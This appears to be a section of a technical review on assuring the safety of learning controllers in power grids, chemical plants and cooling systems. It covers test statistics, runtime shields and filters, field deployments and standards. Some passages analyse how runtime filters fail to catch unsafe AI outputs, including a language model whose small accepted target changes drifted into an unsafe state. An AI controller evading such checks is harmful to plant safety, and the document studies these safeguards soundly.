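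The example also shows that a well-organised argument can rest on weak statistics. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate below 58%, so it doesn't show that the true rate meets the required 60%. The result of 57.6% in 250 trials doesn't show that the true rate is below 60% either. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the tests compared it with an average number of steps.

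### What the person who approves the controller receives

For the tank, each kind of evidence could support a different statement:

| Evidence | Example of a supported statement | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean random fills | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of fills overflow in the tested conditions | The rate in other conditions |
| Boundary tests | Overflows begin when the gauge lags by 40 seconds at full inflow | How often the gauge lags that much |
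| DEPLOY-RL | At most 10% of policies from this source are both approved and unsafe | The failure rate of this policy |
| Formal verification | The policy never opens the valve above three-quarters full | Whether the real valve closes in time |
| AMLAS-RL | Every requirement has a planned test and a recorded result | Whether the tests were strong enough |

Legal and technical standards may require further evidence. But no realistic test programme can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a million runs, so approval may have to come in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes staged approval for aircraft. A successful type may make hundreds of millions of flights, while testing before certification might provide only a thousand. The authority therefore needs enough confidence to approve a small fleet for the first six months, and experience from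 those flights then supports approval of a larger fleet for the next six. The argument also relies on evidence from development that the software may contain no faults, which is difficult to provide for a neural network.

After 3,000 clean simulated fills, the upper limit on the tank controller's chance of overflow is 0.1% per fill. If the simulator is accurate, the chance of any overflow in the next 50 real fills is at most 5%. An operator could approve those 50 under supervision and extend the approval as clean fills accumulate, but retraining the policy would restart the count.

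A failure during this period may be hard to offset with further testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many more clean results would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure, and under one of its four statistical models, no number is enough. The approval should therefore specify in advance whether a failure leads to more testing or to a new controller.

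## Results in power grids, process plants and other industries

Running a working plant for a year is a much harder test of a controller than running a simulator. Controllers can be tested in four settings: simulation, a test rig built for experiments, supervised plant use (operators watch and can take over) and unattended plant use. Almost all the grid research is done in simulation. A few process plants and cooling systems have used learning controllers under supervision, but none of the companies describes a plant that runs without operators. The published checks used in the chemical plants are also much simpler than most filters in the research literature.

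### A one-step shield on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) places a shield between a policy and a simulated grid. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit, in which case the controller does nothing for that step. Checking each action takes one power flow calculation, compared with 59 for the N−1 check in the 59-line example, but the shield doesn't test what would happen if a line failed.

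Malik trained the policies on a small grid called Case14, where they could disconnect a line or do nothing. The training did not account for the shield. In a hierarchical version, a higher-level policy chooses a goal for the grid's layout, and a lower layer carries it out and applies the shield. Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
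|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, 30 runs | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% | not given |
| | Policy alone | 164.3 | 92% | none |
| | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 89% | not given |
| Forced line outage, 20 runs | Policy alone | 50.4 | 121% | none |
| | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped in both tests, but it did not keep the grid running in every run. The 30 runs averaged 187.6 of a possible 200 steps, a total loss of 372 steps, so at least two runs ended early. An overload can become unavoidable while the grid is still within its limits, just as overflow was unavoidable once the tank reached 19.97 m, and a one-step check can't recognise such a state.

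The 114% is more surprising, since the shield is supposed to block anything above 98%. This probably happened because an outage overloads lines without any action by the controller, and doing nothing leaves them overloaded. Malik describes safety here as "a runtime invariant", meaning a property that always holds, but it did not hold in the outage results.

The hierarchical controller completed all 20 outage runs, and its shield blocked an average of only one action every four runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy proposing better actions. Malik didn't test the hierarchical policy without the shield in these conditions, so the shield's contribution is unknown.20 runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. At five minutes a step, each run covers less than 17 hours, whereas Dwivedi and colleagues tested their grid controllers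 over whole months.

### Moving the controller to a larger grid

Malik then used the policies on a larger grid without retraining them. The policy alone, the shield alone, the hierarchy alone and the combination all completed 200 steps in every run. Average peak loading was 88% for the policy alone and 87% for the combination. The shield in the combined controller blocked 12.4 actions per run, but the unshielded policy also finished every run, so there is no sign that these blocks prevented a collapse.

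The grid's size is unclear. One passage gives it 59 lines and another 118 buses, but a connected grid with 118 buses needs at least 117 lines. The 59 lines match the 36-bus grid from Dwivedi and colleagues' tests. The paper also doesn't explain how a network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs, trained on the small grid, can be used on a larger one. In a separate transfer test on an unnamed grid, 20 runs averaged 190.2 steps, so some ended early.

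The paper also describes the shield inconsistently. Parts of it mention a limit of 100%, a wider choice of actions, and a search for the nearest acceptable alternative instead of doing nothing. The text still contains a note about inserting the missing charts. The results support the general idea that a one-step check removes some bad actions, but I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

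### Towards the control room

Su and colleagues warn that a method that satisfies every constraint in theory can still violate one on the real system, because the simulation never matches the system exactly.

The programme for LF Energy's September summit in Berlin (LF Energy, 2026) lists a talk by Harald Jendrian of the Technical University of Munich on reinforcement learning agents for the control room. The agents suggest how operators should respond when an outage overloads the grid. They can disconnect a line, split a substation into separate parts or move equipment to a different busbar (a shared conductor in a substation). Masks remove invalid switching actions.

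The agents learn with PowSyBl, an open-source grid analysis library that applies each suggested remedy as part of its N−1 assessment. This assessment is closer to the European rule than the simplified check in the 59-line example, which ignores remedies. In that example, searching for a remedy after every outage could take 7,021 power flows per candidate action. If a trained agent proposed one remedy per outage, testing the outages and the remedies would take at most 118 power flows. If a proposed remedy failed, it would still be unclear whether the outage could be remedied, because a different remedy might have worked.

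The network in the talk is a benchmark model, and the programme lists a live demonstration, not results from an operator's trial. The system is meant to support decisions, so a person would still choose whether to carry out its suggestions.

### A 30-minute check on a distillation column

Research on process plants also relies heavily on simulation, including DEPLOY-RL's tests on a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) examines a filter that looks much further ahead than Malik's, using a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by their boiling points. The targets are proposed by a language model rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the filter would work the same way with either.

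Every five minutes, the language model proposes purity targets for the products at the top and bottom of the column. Conventional controllers adjust the flows to reach these targets. Before the targets take effect, the filter copies the column's current state and simulates the next 30 minutes. It checks the result against nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the simulation breaks a constraint or fails to finish, the filter keeps the last targets it accepted.

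The filter rejected 590 of 1,839 proposals, but 534 of these rejections had the same cause. The target purity for the top product was 99%, which was also the upper safety limit. The conventional controllers often settled slightly above the target, by at most 0.063 percentage points, so the filter rejected even the correct target.

In 221 cases, the filter rejected the correct target and replaced it with the same target. Under one set of operating conditions, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs. There was no earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended immediately. Rosenthal recommends moving the target inside the limit but did not test this. A target of 98.9% would leave enough room for the largest overshoot measured, if the overshoot didn't grow.

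The filter still helped in 318 cases by replacing a poor proposal with the correct target. Under normal operating conditions, its interventions either reduced the control error or left it unchanged.

### How a series of acceptable steps became unsafe

The language model showed a more serious weakness when the feed to the column rose by 20%. In six of ten unfiltered runs under one set of conditions, it kept changing its target to match the product's composition as the composition drifted.

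The filter accepted the first of these changes because each was small and the simulation assumed that the target would stay fixed for the next 30 minutes. By the time the filter rejected a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the filter limited the damage but did not restore the correct purity. The median accumulated error over ten runs fell from 6.40 to 0.49. Adding one clarifying instruction to the language model's prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs and reduced the median to 0.13.

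Unlike a predictive safety filter, Rosenthal's filter doesn't require the simulation to end in a terminal set, so it provides no assurance beyond the 30 minutes. It also falls back on the old target without rechecking it.

Rosenthal reports that the filter intercepted 100% of constraint violations, but cautions that this is true by construction, because the filter's own simulation determined which proposals counted as violations. The filter and the simulated column also use the same model, so the test can't show the errors that differences between the model and a real column would add.

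### Learning the recipe instead of every action

Making fewer decisions also reduces the number of checks. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Chemical plants often run batches from a recipe, a sequence of instructions such as "increase the feed at this rate until the total mass reaches this value". Simple controllers keep the temperature near its setpoint.

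The policy keeps the recipe's structure fixed and chooses 14 numbers in it, including temperatures, rates of increase and controller settings. It sets the numbers for each of the recipe's three phases just before that phase begins. The reward penalises violations and the recipe restricts what the policy can do, but there is no safety filter.

In tests from 50 starting conditions, the learned recipes broke no constraints and finished more than an hour faster on average than a fixed recipe. The best of 288 policies that directly controlled the flows and temperatures broke constraints in 1.54% of the states it visited, and only 58 of the 288 completed all 50 batches within the five-hour limit. The comparison is fairly persuasive because both approaches used the same range of training settings, though 50 batches without a violation are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

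The recipe would also suit a slow constraint check, because engineers could run one check before each of the three phases. The direct policy would need a check for each decision, or roughly 410 per batch, based on its average of 6.32 violations per batch and its violation rate of 1.54% of states. Each recipe check would have to simulate a whole phase, but it could take minutes without delaying hundreds of separate actions.

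Brandner and Lucia argue that a recipe should be safe as long as its numbers stay within a range experts have approved. They don't prove this for the reactor, and they leave trials on a real plant to future work.

### Four years on a chemical plant

The longest-running industrial case is a distillation column at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR when the project started and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Attempts to automate this with conventional controllers had failed.

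The controller came from the automation company Yokogawa, which developed its learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) describes a 2019 test-rig experiment in which the algorithm controlled the water level in three connected tanks. In 2020, it controlled a simulation of an entire chemical plant. For the Yokkaichi column, engineers built a simulator, trained the policy on it, and compared the policy's behaviour with past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions.

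For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted, so each recommendation got a full check by a person. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 recommendations. If none had been dangerous, the rate of dangerous recommendations would be below about one in 5,800 with 95% confidence, assuming independent errors and perfect reviewers. The published accounts don't include the number of recommendations the operators rejected.

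The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of further operation, using 40% less steam than under manual control. According to ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura in Control Global, by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

All of this comes from the companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article. I see no reason to doubt that the controller works, but four good years are weak evidence about rare accidents. If serious failures occur at a constant average rate, four years without one only rule out rates above about 0.75 a year at 95% confidence. The model also changed during that time. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new version began operating in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, while the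 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after maintenance.

Human supervision was sometimes difficult too. During the 35-day test, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. Operators can't necessarily tell whether an unfamiliar action is dangerous or better than what people would do.

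### Gas processing and cooling

Yokogawa (2025) reports a more recent installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learning controllers operate the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Engineers trained them in a simulator, assessed their reliability, and introduced them in three phases. Early results show that use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, fell by 10–15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. The evaluation was still under way when the company published these figures in October 2025.

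Cooling is a lower-risk application. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments at two facilities, run with the building-equipment company Trane. Energy use fell by about 9% at one facility and 13% at the other. The reinforcement learning controller recommended setpoints, and the existing equipment controllers carried them out.

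*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these experiments had two types of constraint. Limits on actions, such as the lowest water temperature the controller may request, can be enforced exactly, but enforcing limits on future sensor readings depends on predictions, which can be wrong. Of the field systems described here, this one comes closest to using a learned filter.

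Google's data centre cooling is a less certain example of reinforcement learning. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* says that AI directly controls the cooling, replacing a 2016 system whose recommendations people carried out. According to Cooling Post, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and selects those that use the least energy within the safety constraints. This may be predictive control instead of reinforcement learning, so the survey doesn't count it as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning.

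The table shows the published safeguards in each case.

| Installation | Check on the controller's actions | What remained in place |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Fixed, rule-based limits | Alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown and manual control |
| Aramco gas plant | No separate check described | Safety functions of the existing plant |
| Trane facilities | Action limits and predicted sensor readings | The existing control sequence, which takes over if no action is safe |
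| Google data centres | Low-confidence actions discarded, then a list of constraints from the operators | Verification by the local control system, and manual control at any time |

The details on Google's constraint list come from DataCentreNews UK. The companies' accounts of the two process plants omit how often the learning controller acts and how often a safeguard had to intervene. Without an intervention rate, we can't tell whether the policy was safe by itself or relied heavily on the safeguards.

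Research on data-centre cooling has gone further than these public accounts. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes learned models that replace detailed airflow simulations, which are too slow for real-time control. It also cites work in which correcting the policy's actions reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to the reward did. But the review concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

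### Why protection stays separate

In a typical process plant, the ordinary control system keeps production running smoothly. A separate protection system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts equipment down when a measurement reaches a fixed limit. An *interlock* is a simpler safeguard that prevents an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it may let a pump start only when its outlet is open. At ENEOS, Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

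One reason is that the policy itself comes with no guarantee. Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" as the guarantee that model-free reinforcement learning provides for a running system. A fixed shut-off is much easier to test than a neural network, and engineers don't have to retest it whenever they retrain the policy.

Separation also makes it less likely that one fault disables both the filter and the shut-off. Suppose the learning controller and its filter would overfill the tank once in 1,000 fills, and a separate shut-off fails once in 100 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 100,000 fills. But if both systems rely on the same level gauge, which sticks once in 10,000 fills, the gauge alone could cause overflows ten times as often.

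A filter is still worth having, because every shutdown interrupts production and risks an overflow if the protection fails. For example, a tank might be filled 1,000 times a year and have a shut-off that fails about once in 100 uses. If an unfiltered policy triggers the shut-off in one fill out of 100, there are ten shutdowns a year and an overflow about once in ten years. A filter that reduces this to one fill in 1,000 cuts shutdowns to one a year and overflows to about one a century.

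To achieve this, the filter has to keep the level below the automatic shut-off point as well as the physical limit. The British guidance sets the shut-off for the 20 m tank at 19.92 m. A filter designed only to prevent an overflow would allow full inflow until the level reached 19.96 m, so the shut-off would trigger first. To stay below 19.92 m, the controller has to begin closing the valve at 19.88 m.

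The filter matters more where no simple shutdown makes the system safe. Protective relays on a grid can disconnect an overloaded line, but the power then moves to other lines and may overload them too. No relay measures whether the grid would survive the next outage. Similarly, a reactor may stay well within its temperature and pressure limits while making an unusable product. In such cases, the filter may be the only automatic check on the constraint.

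### Standards and law

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. Both rate protective functions by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 times when needed, and SIL 2 means between one in 100 and one in 1,000. The unfiltered tank policy causes ten shutdowns a year, which is too many for these ranges to apply, so engineers would have to assess the shut-off by its dangerous failures per hour instead.

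IEC 61511 allows engineers to assume at most a tenfold risk reduction from a protective function in an ordinary control system. This limit would apply to a learned filter in that system, however well it performed in tests. To claim a larger reduction, engineers would have to build the filter as a safety system, with the documentation and development process that the standards require. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

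ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI and functional safety more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The ENEOS column is an example of the second. The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is planned to set them.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A component counts if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A learned filter that prevents grid overloads could qualify. A controller that only saves energy is less likely to, particularly if independent protection prevents its errors from causing harm, but the classification depends on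 the installation.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to critical infrastructure from August 2026 and to safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the deadline operators should plan for depends on the version in force.
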